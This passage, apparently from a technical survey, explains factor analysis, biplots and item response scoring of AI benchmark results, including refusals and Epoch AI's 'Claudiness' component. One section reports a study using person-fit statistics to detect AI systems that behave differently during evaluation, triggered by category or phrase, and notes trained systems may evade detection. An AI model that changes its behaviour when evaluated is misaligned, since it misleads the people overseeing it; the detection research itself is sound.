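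When the factors are strong, the quick method can bend one dimension into an arc, as a linear analysis can when items have very different pass rates. In one simulation, its second dimension was an artifact, and the true second factor appeared only as the third dimension. Fithian and Josse think the plots often lead to the same interpretation. But AI systems on a leaderboard usually differ a great deal, so analysts should expect the arc and check any interesting second dimension against a fitted nominal model.

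### AI studies of wrong options

Most AI evaluations discard the information that these methods need. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, scores refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing outputs as incorrect. In a factor analysis of these scores, a server timeout would count as evidence of low medical knowledge.

Even on yes/no questions, a pass/fail code can hide the main difference between AI systems. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) includes a BIG-Bench Hard task on which BgGPT passed all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their accuracies are 49% and 51%, and a factor analysis of the passes would separate the items by correct answer. The simplest explanation is that BgGPT always answered "Yes" and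 Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", which a table of their answers would show directly.

*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of which option AI systems choose, covering 189 systems and 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks. Fei, Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first application of the nominal response model to language models. They used the probability that each system gave to every option, rather than a single chosen option, and did not let the systems reason first.

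They extended Bock's model with three features of AI systems. One parameter describes how concentrated a system's probabilities are, a second set describes its preference for positions such as A or B, and a third describes what it falls back on when an item is too hard. They then hid a fifth of the results at a time and predicted them:

| Model | Preferred option predicted correctly | Log-loss for options |
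|---|---|---|
| Best pass/fail models | 64.3% | 0.988 |
| Nominal response model, chosen options | 67.0% | 0.917 |
| Nominal response model, probabilities | 65.7% | 0.939 |
| Extended model | 70.7% | 0.818 |

The pass/fail models had to spread the probability of a failure over the wrong options according to how popular each was in the training data. Bock's model improves on this because it lets the popularity of a wrong option change with ability. The three extensions improve it further, but the results don't show which one matters. Removing any one raises the log-loss by at most 0.002, while removing all three raises it by 0.121. The extensions can apparently compensate for one another, so an estimated position bias may partly describe a fallback habit, or the reverse.

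Fei and colleagues calculate that knowing which wrong option a system chose adds 101% to the Fisher information in a pass/fail result. They point out that the gain was positive on every benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the formula can't give a negative gain, and it also counts random errors in the estimated slopes as information. A more direct test ranked systems by ability using only their wrong answers, and included only systems that weren't used to estimate the item parameters. This ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from all the data. Both rankings came from the same statistical model, so the test doesn't show that the ability is the one people care about.

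In an outside comparison with the Arena ratings of 48 systems, the rank correlation was 0.92 for the extended model and 0.87 for plain accuracy. Bock's original model did worse than accuracy, with 0.83 for chosen options and 0.77 for probabilities. Using more of the data can therefore make an ability estimate less valid if the estimate partly reflects a system's confidence or its tendency to choose option A. With 48 systems, the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

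Rare options are another difficulty. *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options* (Smith, Kazmi and colleagues, 2024) used the nominal model to rank the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, with more than 9,000 sets of responses in each data set. The rankings differed noticeably between data sets, perhaps because some options were much rarer in one than in another. Among 189 AI systems, only about four would choose an option with a 2% share. Option probabilities help because every system that discloses them provides some data on every option.

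### AI studies of refusals

The model by Fei and colleagues has a single ability factor and no category for refusals. No published study appears to have fitted a factor model to AI results with correct, wrong and refused as separate outcomes. Research on refusals mostly examines one AI system at a time to see whether it refuses the right questions.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses two hidden propensities with thresholds, much like those behind a tetrachoric correlation. One determines whether the system refuses a question, and the other whether it would be wrong if forced to answer. Their correlation across questions measures how well refusals match ignorance. If a system refuses half the questions and would get half of all questions wrong when forced to answer, it answers 25% of all questions correctly and 25% wrongly at a correlation of 0, compared with 36% and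 14% at a correlation of 0.64.

If sequential splitting starts with "answered or not", part of what looks like knowledge is skill at choosing which questions to answer. In the second case, 72% of the answers are correct, but the system would pass only 50% of the items if it had to answer them all. A table of correct, wrong and refused outcomes can't separate knowledge from this skill, because the table has two free proportions and the model has three unknowns. The evaluator also needs results from forced answering, or from prompts that make the system refuse more or less often.

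*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives some reason to expect more than one factor. It measured how confident AI systems were in their answers to a set of questions, some of which had no answer. Confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Knowing whether an answer is right and recognizing that a question has none thus seem to need different signals. However, this finding is about signals within a system and doesn't show that systems differ from one another along two dimensions.

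A factor analysis of refusals would need many systems. With three outcomes and two factors, the nominal model has six free parameters per item, compared with two for a pass/fail curve. Sequential splitting with one factor per split has four, but the second split uses only the systems that failed. If 80 systems attempt an item and 90% pass, only eight can be used to estimate whether failures tend to be refusals or errors. Such items would almost always need equal slopes or a prior on the slopes.

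## Reading biplots of multi-category outcomes

A biplot shows the results of a factor or component analysis in one plot, with AI systems as points and items as arrows. Arrows work well for numerical scores and pass/fail items. They also work for grades if all of an item's thresholds share one slope. They can mislead when an outcome has three or more unordered categories, because a category may be most common in the middle of the plot and rarer on both sides, which a single arrow can't show.

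### Points, arrows and projections

The statistician K. R. Gabriel introduced the biplot in 1971. It approximates a table Y, after the analyst has subtracted each column's average, by the product of two smaller tables:

Y ≈ AB′

A has a row for each AI system and B has a row for each item (B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped). In a flat plot each row has two numbers, which are the coordinates of a system's point or of the tip of an item's arrow. The predicted outcome of system i on item j, relative to the item's average, is:

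aᵢ₁bⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂

This is the linear factor model without its intercept and residual. The factor scores are the points and the loadings are the arrows.

Suppose a benchmark's arrow ends at (0.3, 0.4) and a system's point is at (2, 1). The predicted score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, or one unit above average. A reader can get the same number from the picture by dropping a perpendicular from the point to the line through the arrow. The perpendicular meets the line 2 units from the origin, and multiplying that distance by the arrow's length of 0.5 gives 1. The perpendicular from a system at (0, 2.5) meets the line at the same place, so that system has the same predicted score.

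*Biplots in Practice* (Greenacre, 2010) shows how to add a scale to each arrow so that readers can skip the multiplication. The distance between marks is one divided by the arrow's length, which is 2 in this example. Predicted scores therefore change faster along longer arrows.

### Distances or angles

Analysts usually get A and B from the singular value decomposition, which writes the table as UDV′. The columns of U and V have unit length. D contains one singular value for each dimension, and a large value means that the dimension accounts for much of the variation. The analyst can combine D with either the systems or the items. Hernández-Sánchez, Vicente-González and colleagues (2025), in *Logistic Biplots for Ordinal Variables Based on Alternating Gradient Descent*, trace both versions to Gabriel:

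- **A = UD and B = V:** The distance between two points approximates how much the two systems' results differ.
- **A = U and B = VD:** The cosine of the angle between two arrows approximates the correlation between the two items.

The product AB′ is the same in both versions, so projecting a point onto an arrow gives the same prediction. In the first version, however, the angles between arrows are unreliable. If the plot could have as many dimensions as items, every pair of arrows would be at right angles, however strongly the items correlate. In the second version, the distances between points are unreliable because the points have the same spread along every dimension. If the first singular value is three times the second, a gap of 1 between two systems along the second dimension represents a difference in results only a third as large as the same gap along the first.

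Some plots use UD for the systems and VD for the items. Greenacre points out that this is not a biplot, because projections no longer recover the data unless the singular values are nearly equal.

### What two dimensions leave out

In the invented table of six AI systems, A and B have the same scores for calculation and recall, so their points coincide. But A passes item 3 and fails item 6, and B does the reverse. Systems whose points lie together in a biplot can still differ in ways its two dimensions don't show.

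A high overall fit doesn't guarantee that every arrow is accurate. One of Greenacre's examples is a two-dimensional map of 30 sea-bed sites that shows 74% of the variation between them. It explains 96% of the variance for one group of species but only 15% for another.

Short arrows need particular caution. With standardized data and uncorrelated factors, an arrow's length is the item's correlation with the two factors combined, so at a length of 0.6 the factors explain only 36% of the item's variance. In *Factor Analysis Biplots for Continuous, Binary and Ordinal Data*, Valdés-Rodríguez, Vicente-González and Vicente-Villardón (2025) suggest that analysts could leave out arrows shorter than 0.6. In their plot of protein sources in the diets of 25 European countries, the arrows for fish and white meat were long enough to interpret, but those for milk and for fruit and vegetables were not.

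The angle between two short arrows means very little. If two items both have loadings of 0.2 and 0.1, the angle between their arrows is zero, which looks like a perfect correlation. But these loadings account for a correlation of only 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, and any remaining correlation depends on factors that the plot doesn't show.

### Pass/fail items

The logistic biplot for pass/fail items keeps the points and arrows but predicts the log-odds of a pass:

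log(p/(1 − p)) = dⱼ + aᵢ₁bⱼ₁ + aᵢ₂bⱼ₂

Systems with the same chance of passing still lie on a straight line perpendicular to the arrow, so projection works as before. The probability marks are unevenly spaced, though. If the arrow has a length of 2 and a system at the origin has a 50% chance, the 60% mark is 0.20 units from the origin, the 90% mark is 1.10 units and the 99% mark is 2.30 units. The distance from 90% to 99% is about six times the distance from 50% to 60%.

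The chance of a pass at the origin is often far from 50%. In another of Greenacre's examples, a species has a 94% chance of being present at a site with average pollution and depth. His coefficients imply that a site would have to lie 2.3 standard deviations from the origin, in the direction opposite to the arrow, for the chance to fall to 50%. Similarly, most systems on the side of the origin opposite an easy benchmark item's arrow would still pass that item.

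An arrow alone therefore shows the direction in which an item becomes easier to pass, but not how difficult the item is. Vicente-Villardón and Hernández Sánchez (2014), in *Logistic Biplots for Ordinal Data with an Application to Job Satisfaction*, recommend marking the point on the arrow's line where the chance of passing is 50%. A perpendicular line through this point separates the systems that will probably pass from those that will probably fail.

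### Ordered grades

In the graded response model, all the thresholds of an item share one slope on each factor, so a single arrow can represent all the grades. Parallel boundaries cross the arrow where the most likely grade changes. For the five-point rubric item with a loading of 0.8 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the boundaries are at θ = −1.82, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.82. A system at θ = 1 falls between the last two, so its most likely grade is 4.

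Sometimes a grade has no segment on the arrow because it is never the most likely one. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call such a grade "hidden". They analyzed how 12,193 people with doctorates in Spain rated 11 aspects of their jobs on a four-point scale. Ten aspects had all four segments, but "somewhat satisfied" was hidden for job security. Some people may still have chosen it, but some other grade was more likely at every position.

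With three grades and a logistic curve, the middle grade has a segment only if its two thresholds are more than 2 ln 2 = 1.39 log-odds apart. When Valdés-Rodríguez and colleagues surveyed 201 volunteers about politics and their organizations, the middle grade had no segment for any three-grade question. They suggest that the respondents didn't clearly understand the middle options. Their method may also have contributed, because their formula for converting loadings and thresholds to a logistic model leaves out the constant 1.702. This makes the thresholds 41% closer together than they should be, which could hide a middle grade that would otherwise have a segment.

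A single arrow is also wrong if the thresholds don't share a slope, as in the earlier example of a rubric that grades both refusal and politeness. As an informal check, Valdés-Rodríguez and colleagues propose refitting the grades as separate pass/fail cuts, or with a nominal model, and comparing the slopes. If the arrows for the cuts point in clearly different directions, the item needs more than one arrow.

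Arrow lengths can be less stable than arrow directions. Vicente-Villardón and Hernández Sánchez had analyzed the same doctorate survey earlier with a different algorithm. Both analyses separated the intellectual side of the job from pay and conditions. But a measure of how well the model fits each question ranged from 0.10 to 0.97 in the earlier analysis and from 0.36 to 0.65 in the later one. They suspected that the near-perfect values came from slopes growing without limit.

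### A category that peaks in the middle

Suppose a one-factor nominal response model gives wrong answers, refusals and correct answers weights of 1, exp(θ + 1) and exp(2θ). The chance of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. The last column of the table shows the chance of a refusal if its weight is exp(θ − 1) instead.

| Ability θ | Wrong | Refused | Correct | Refused, with −1 instead of +1 |
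|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 11% |
| 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 16% |
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 11% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% | 88% | 2% |

With the original weights, refusals rise from 12% to 58% and then fall back to 12% as θ increases. A linear analysis with a 0/1 column for refusals would miss this pattern. If θ is distributed symmetrically around 0, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and the loading is exactly zero. The arrow for refusals then has no length, which wrongly suggests that refusing is unrelated to ability.

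The nominal model does give refusals a slope, but its sign depends on the comparison:

- log(refused/wrong) = θ + 1
- log(refused/correct) = 1 − θ

The slope for refusals is +1 against wrong answers and −1 against correct ones. Each slope accurately compares two outcomes, but a reader who takes the +1 to describe the overall chance of a refusal will wrongly conclude that the strongest systems refuse most often. A system at θ = 3 refuses only 12% of the time.

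The arrows depend only on the slopes, so changing the intercept from +1 to −1 leaves them the same. But with the new intercept, refusal is never the most likely outcome, and its probability peaks at 16%.

A scale can show the peak in refusals, which a single arrow cannot. Greenacre mentions scales whose values rise and then fall, although analysts rarely use them. Here the marks would run from 12% up to 58% and back down. Another option is to show the whole item on one axis and mark the most likely outcome in each interval. With the original weights, the most likely outcome is a wrong answer below −1, a refusal between −1 and 1, and a correct answer above 1.

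A linear analysis of many such items may give refusals long arrows on a second dimension that is only the familiar arc produced by a curved relation to the first. Readers could mistake this arc for a separate tendency to refuse.

### Regions and category points

With two factors, a straight line separates the points where one category is more likely than another from those where it is less likely. These lines divide the plot into convex regions, one for each category that is the most likely outcome somewhere. (In a convex region, the straight line between any two points stays inside the region.)

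The earlier example with knowledge and caution has three such regions. The weights are 1 for a wrong answer, exp(1.5 × knowledge) for a correct answer and exp(1.5 × caution) for a refusal. A wrong answer is most likely when both scores are negative. Otherwise, a correct answer is most likely if knowledge is higher than caution, and a refusal if caution is higher.

If wrong answers are the baseline, the arrow for refusals points straight along the caution axis. Two systems with a caution score of 1 therefore have the same projection on the arrow, and both are 4.5 times as likely to refuse as to answer wrongly. But if their knowledge scores are −2 and 2, the first refuses 81% of the time and the second 18%, because the second answers most items correctly and has fewer left to refuse or get wrong.

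The direction in which the probability of a correct answer rises fastest also depends on a system's scores. For the cautious system, with scores of 1 on both factors, this direction is 39 degrees from the knowledge axis, towards less caution. For the bold system, with a knowledge score of 0 and a caution score of −1, the angle is only 10 degrees. The angles differ because the cautious system can gain correct answers by refusing less, whereas the bold system already refuses very little.

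*Logistic Biplot for Nominal Data* (Hernández Sánchez and Vicente-Villardón, 2013) replaces the arrows with one point for each category, placed so that the point nearest to a system marks its most likely outcome. In the example, suitable points are (−1, −1) for "wrong", (1, −1) for "correct" and (−1, 1) for "refused". The cautious system is 2.8 units from "wrong" and 2 units from both "correct" and "refused", which are equally likely for it.

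The distances can't be converted into probabilities, however, because moving the three category points to (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (−3, 3) would produce the same regions. With four or more categories, there may be no set of points that reproduces the regions exactly, so the method uses the closest match. Hernández Sánchez and Vicente-Villardón warn that the result depends heavily on how well the nominal model fits, and advise plotting only items with a reasonable fit.

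They tested the method on 20 farms on a Dutch island, described by four categorical variables. The plot predicted 14 of the table's 80 entries wrongly, compared with 21 for multiple correspondence analysis. This is limited evidence because they counted errors on the same few farms they used to fit the model. The plot also had no region for biological farming, although three farms practiced it.

### Choosing a display

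Category regions show which outcome is most likely, but not how likely it is. In the knowledge and caution example, all three outcomes have a one-third chance at the origin, yet a system slightly to one side of it falls into a single region. Regions also omit hidden categories. If AI systems gave a dangerous answer to 2% of requests and never did so more often than they refused, a region plot would leave out the outcome that matters most to a safety evaluator.

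Probability curves avoid both problems. With one factor, the analyst draws a curve for each category, and the peak in refusals is easy to see. With two factors, the analyst can hold one fixed and draw the curves along the other, or shade the plot by the probability of one category. But every item needs its own plot, so the method is practical only for selected items. Region plots have the same limitation. Hernández Sánchez and Vicente-Villardón found that a plot overlaying the regions for just four variables was almost unreadable.

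Arrows remain accurate for unordered categories if each one represents a contrast with a named baseline. A label such as "refused rather than wrong" shows that the arrow represents the odds between two outcomes, which readers may mistake for a probability if the label is only "refused".

An ordinary biplot is still a good first look at a large table because it is fast and shows many items at once. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also ran a standard principal component analysis on the doctorate survey. Two components explained 45% of the variance, compared with 66% for two factors in their ordinal model, though these percentages aren't directly comparable because the ordinal model explains variance in the underlying propensities. Both plots separated the same two groups of questions, so either would have been enough to see which aspects of job satisfaction go together.

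A quick biplot is less informative if the analyst dummy-codes the categories. Greenacre analyzed the answers of 2,107 people in Spain to eight survey questions, coded as 39 columns of 0s and 1s. The biplot's two dimensions accounted for only 10.6% and 8.2% of the variation, and he notes that readers can't recover individual answers from such a plot. The plot did show that people who gave extreme answers to one question tended to do so on others, which can guide further analysis.

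An analyst can check a category's arrow before relying on it by sorting the systems by their position along a factor, dividing them into thirds and counting how often each third produced that outcome. With normally distributed abilities and the original weights in the three-category example, the refusal rates would be about 44%, 57% and 44%. With enough systems, these counts would reveal the peak in the middle third, which the arrow does not show.

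### Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses scores on whole benchmarks as its columns. These have no unordered categories, so arrows are suitable in principle, but some scores are missing and the components are hard to interpret.

The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and AI systems with scores on at least eight of them. Epoch AI kept the best score when a system had been tested with several reasoning settings. It converted the scores to log-odds, filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar systems, and then ran a principal component analysis.

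The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. The 12 largest ranged from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI interprets this component as general capability.

The second component had large positive weights for four agentic benchmarks, from 0.33 for the Factorio Learning Environment to 0.42 for The Agent Company. Its large negative weights were for two vision benchmarks, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and for FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five systems with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

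The five systems at the other end, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The sign of a component is arbitrary, and reversing it would put these five at the top, so the component is better described as how much more a system resembles Claude than OpenAI's systems. A low score on it also doesn't mean that a system is bad at agentic tasks, because the predicted benchmark score also depends on general capability.

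If a reader plotted the published weights as arrows, the angles between them would not approximate correlations. The squares of the listed weights add up to about 0.8 for each component, and Epoch AI reports that the lists cover about 80% of the total weight, so the weights are the unit-length columns of V, before multiplication by the singular values. Plotted from these weights, the arrow for FrontierMath Tier 4 is 54 degrees from the general component. If the second component had a fifth of the variance of the first, the correct angle would be about 31 degrees, and the unscaled plot would make the benchmark look much less related to general capability than it is.

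The missing scores are a bigger concern. The two lists of weights include 18 different benchmarks, so a system with only eight scores has more imputed values than real ones. Imputation copies patterns from similar systems, and the systems most similar to one version of Claude may well be other versions of Claude. Imputation could therefore strengthen a component that separates families of systems.

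The log-odds conversion reduces the distortion from saturated benchmarks, but luck on a single problem can shift a score near zero as much as a nearly perfect one. This matters most for very hard benchmarks.

Epoch AI compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second one only borderline significant. This comparison is fair only if the random tables have the same missing entries and the analyst fills them in the same way, because imputation can create correlations even in random data. The five versions of Claude are also not independent evidence.

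Epoch AI treats the component as weak evidence that developers have to improve different skills separately, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. A more convincing analysis would use only benchmarks on which most systems have measured rather than imputed scores, and only one system from each family. If the same contrast between agentic tasks and mathematics still appeared, imputation and similarity within families would be much less likely explanations.

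## Posterior factor scores for AI systems

Once an analyst has estimated the items' slopes and difficulties, the next step is to turn each AI system's row of outcomes into a score on the factor. The usual method is Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

As in Bock and Aitkin's algorithm, the prior is the assumed distribution of ability, usually a standard normal, and the likelihood is the probability of the system's whole row of outcomes at a given ability. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled to add up to 1, and gives the probability of each ability once the outcomes are known.

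### A score from three items

Suppose a test has three items with a logistic slope of 1.5 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let ability take only five values. The table shows the calculation for a system that passes only the two easier items and for one that passes all three.

| Ability θ | Prior | Chance of passing only the two easier items | Posterior | Chance of passing all three | Posterior |
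|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −1 | 24.4% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 40.3% | 33.4% | 51.6% | 7.5% | 17.9% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 38.9% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 17.2% | 3.6% | 77.0% | 25.0% |

Analysts usually report the posterior mean as the score and the posterior standard deviation as its uncertainty. The first system has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.69. The second system has a mean of 1.06, but its maximum likelihood estimate is infinite because a higher ability always makes a perfect row more probable.

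The coarse grid distorts the second result because it includes no ability values above 2. With a finer and wider grid, the first system's figures stay the same, but the second system's mean rises to 1.11 and its standard deviation rises from 0.67 to 0.73. All the figures below for this test use the finer grid.

Some analysts report the posterior's mode (its peak) instead of its mean, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do for their safety benchmarks. The modes here are 0.34 and 1.05, so the choice matters little unless the posterior is lopsided.

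The standard deviations are large compared with the gap between the two systems. If we treat the posteriors as normal and independent, the probability that the second system is stronger is only about 77%. This figure is slightly too high because the calculation treats the estimated slopes and difficulties as known.

### Shrinkage

The maximum likelihood estimate of the first system's ability is 0.62. The prior pulls this down to 0.35, towards the prior mean of 0. This effect, called shrinkage, is strongest when there is little evidence. If the test had ten items at each difficulty and the system passed the 20 easier ones, its maximum likelihood estimate would still be 0.62, but its posterior mode would be 0.57 instead of 0.34.

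Shrinkage reduces the average error across many systems if the prior describes them well, but it can be unfair to a particular system. A strong system with results on only a few items will score lower than an equally strong one with results on many.

A system's score also depends on which population the prior describes. In a leaderboard full of small, old systems, a prior centered on their average pulls a new frontier system's score towards that average. If the prior had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the system that passed the two easier items would score 0.85. Joint maximum likelihood does not require a prior, and Chen and colleagues note that its estimates approach those of marginal maximum likelihood as the numbers of test-takers and items grow.

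### Where a test is precise

The test information function shows how precisely a set of items measures ability at each point of the scale. It is the sum of the items' Fisher information:

I(θ) = Σⱼ aⱼ² Pⱼ(θ)(1 − Pⱼ(θ))

Without a prior, the standard error of a score is about 1/√I(θ). A standard normal prior adds 1 to the information, so the posterior standard deviation is roughly 1/√(1 + I(θ)). For the three-item test:

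| Ability θ | Information | Standard error without a prior | Approximate posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 2.76 | 0.94 |

The values for negative abilities are the same. At θ = 3 the test adds almost nothing to the prior, whose standard deviation is 1, because a system that strong will nearly always pass all three items, and a perfect row shows only that its ability is high.

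A longer test has the same problem if its items are all too easy or too hard. Junker, Schofield and Taylor (2012), in *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis*, derive the standard error for a test whose items all have a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. With 20 items, the standard error is 0.45 at θ = 0 and 1.68 at θ = 4. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, precision also fell among the strongest systems, but because the hardest items tended to have shallow slopes and so gave little information about ability, not because the items were too easy.

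An evaluator can use the information function to choose items. In adaptive testing, a computer picks the most informative item at the system's current estimated ability, records the outcome, updates the estimate and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this with systems they had not used to estimate the item parameters. For HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items predicted the full benchmark score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. But with 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

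### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood multiplies the items' probabilities, which is correct only under local independence. Suppose the middle item of the three-item test appears twice with slightly different wording, and every system gets the same outcome on both versions. The second version adds no evidence, but for the system that passed the two easier items, the formula counts it as a new pass. The mean rises from 0.35 to 0.58 and the standard deviation falls from 0.69 to 0.64, so the score is less accurate but looks more certain. With five versions of the item, the mean would be 0.98 and the standard deviation 0.56.

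Dummy coding has the same effect. Coding each of the three items as two dummies, one for passing and one for failing, lowers the standard deviation to 0.56 even though the data are the same.

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but items can also overlap in part. School tests often ask several questions about one reading passage, and psychometricians call such a group a testlet. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* repeats a warning by Yen that ignoring the dependence within a testlet overstates the precision of scores and biases the discrimination estimates. One remedy, according to *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, is to treat the testlet as a single item with several categories, so four questions about one passage would become one item graded from 0 to 4. This removes the false precision but discards information about which questions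 the system passed.

The alternative is to give each bundle its own factor, as a bifactor model does for benchmarks. This can greatly change the uncertainty. In the earlier example, every item had a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's factor. The posterior standard deviation of general ability could never fall below 0.55, however many items the benchmark had, because a high score might come from either factor. An analyst who ignored the benchmark factor would wrongly expect it to shrink to zero as the benchmark grew. Spreading the items over six such benchmarks would lower the limit to 0.26.

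### Scores that hide an odd pattern

When all items have the same slope, the posterior depends only on how many items a system passed. A system that fails the easiest of the three items and passes the two harder ones therefore gets the same score, 0.35, as one that passes the two easier ones, even though the first system's outcomes are 20 times less probable at any ability. The first system may have seen the harder items in training or failed the easy one on purpose.

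Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a system's row of results is, given its estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether such a statistic can detect AI systems that change their behavior during an evaluation. They told systems they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the experiment, this instruction applied to every HarmBench request, only to the harm category where the system was weakest, or only to requests with a trigger phrase.

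With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary systems, the statistic caught 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs where the system was cautious throughout, because their results looked like those of a system that normally refuses more. Comparing the new ability estimate with an old one caught 84% of these. The systems were only following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a system trained to evade detection may be harder to catch.

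### Using scores as if they were exact

Researchers often use factor scores in a second analysis, for example to see whether larger AI systems have more of an ability. This treats the scores as exact measurements. On the three-item test, the posterior means have a variance of only about 0.50, although the abilities have a variance of 1. The other half is uncertainty that a table of scores leaves out.

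The effect of using posterior means in place of true abilities depends on the analysis. Suppose that an outcome depends only on ability, with a slope of 1, and that ability correlates at 0.6 with the logarithm of parameter count. If half the variance of ability is missing from the scores, and an analyst predicts the outcome from both the posterior mean and log parameter count, the estimated slopes are 0.78 for ability and 0.37 for log parameter count, whose true effect is zero. Log parameter count gets a positive slope because it correlates with the part of ability that the scores miss, so the analyst could wrongly conclude that size has its own effect on the outcome.

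Bhaktha and Lechner (2021), in *To Score or Not to Score?*, measured such errors in a simulation designed to resemble personality questionnaires. They used 4, 8 or 12 items with five ordered categories, and samples of 300 or 1,000 people. An outcome depended on a skill and a second variable, which correlated with each other at 0.3. The five kinds of score they computed correlated almost perfectly with each other.

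The scores still gave very different slopes for the skill. In the worst conditions, the slope was too small by 9% with posterior means, 35% with standardized average responses, and 55% with a corrected form of maximum likelihood. The slope of the second variable was too large by up to 20%, regardless of the score. Two kinds of score can therefore correlate almost perfectly without being interchangeable.

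Shrinkage narrows the spread of posterior means by just enough to keep the slope about right, but only if the analyst leaves the scores on their original scale. When Bhaktha and Lechner standardized them, the bias rose to as much as 37%.

#### A second factor analysis

Ability scores can correlate less or more strongly than the abilities themselves. Suppose two abilities correlate at 0.8, and a separate three-item test measures each with equal precision. If the analyst scores each ability from its own test alone, the posterior means will correlate at only about 0.40. If the analyst scores both together, with a prior that includes their correlation, each test also influences the other ability's score, and the posterior means correlate at about 0.94. A factor analysis would therefore understate what the abilities share if it used the separate scores, and overstate it if it used the joint scores.

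Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored each safety benchmark separately before their factor analysis. They acknowledge that measurement error pulls the correlations between benchmarks towards zero, and so regard their factor correlations as conservative. This doesn't quite follow, because independent errors lower the loadings but not necessarily the correlations between factors. The effect should be small anyway, since each benchmark had at least 200 items. Their direct analysis of the items also found more than one factor.

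### Drawing several values, or fitting everything at once

One remedy is to draw several abilities for each system at random from its posterior. Educational researchers call these draws plausible values. The analyst runs the second analysis once with each set of draws and averages the results. *Beyond screen time* (2026), a study of students' digital skills, gives the standard formula for the variance of that average:

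T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

Here m is the number of sets, W is the average squared standard error within a set, and B is the variance of the estimates between sets. Suppose five sets give slopes of 0.40, 0.46, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.05. The average slope is 0.44, W is 0.0025 and B is 0.00125. T is then 0.004, so the standard error rises to 0.063.

The draws must come from a posterior that accounts for the other variables in the analysis. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* describes this as combining the likelihood with a background model, which predicts ability from variables other than the test results. To relate ability to parameter count, an analyst should make each system's prior depend on its parameter count. Otherwise, draws from the three-item test would show only half the true relation, because half of each draw's variance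 is noise unrelated to size.

Averaging the draws into a single score doesn't preserve the correlations between factors. *Correlation-preserving mean plausible values as a basis for prediction* (2022) notes that the average of 500 or more draws is practically an ordinary factor score, which has the same problem, and proposes a transformation that restores the correlations.

Separate draws also describe the spread of abilities better than posterior means do. No system can have a posterior mean above 1.11 on the three-item test, yet 7% of a standard normal population has an ability above 1.5. Marsman, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *What can we learn from Plausible Values?*, prove that the distribution of plausible values approaches the true distribution of ability as the number of items grows.

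The other remedy is to fit everything jointly, without computing scores first. In the joint model that Junker and colleagues recommend, one equation relates the items to ability, another relates ability to background variables, and a third relates the outcome to both. The uncertainty about each ability then carries through to the slopes. In Bhaktha and Lechner's simulation, the bias never exceeded about 1% with joint fitting and 6% with plausible values. The simulation favored both methods, because the analysts knew which variables to include and the data closely followed their models.

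Hardy and colleagues used joint fitting to estimate how general ability on the Open LLM Leaderboard rises with parameter count, allowing for differences between the people and organizations that submitted systems. The resulting general scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, but only one system from the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% by general score.

### Borrowing strength across 56 subjects

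Xie and colleagues reduce the error in subject scores by pulling a system's estimated abilities in different subjects towards each other. Their MMLU data cover 4,272 AI systems and 13,232 items in 56 subjects. Each subject has between 91 and 1,534 items, with a median of 173. The median correlation between accuracies in different subjects is 0.92, so a system's results in one subject provide a lot of information about its ability in others.

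Each system has a separate ability in every subject, and each item follows a two-parameter logistic curve that depends only on the ability in its own subject. The method also gives each system a general ability. To measure how far subject t departs from it, Xie and colleagues use the sine of the angle between the two lists of abilities, which equals √(1 − r²) when r is their correlation. The sine is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they are unrelated. The method then minimizes:

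Σₜ Lₜ/Jₜ + λ Σₜ sin(θ_G, θₜ)

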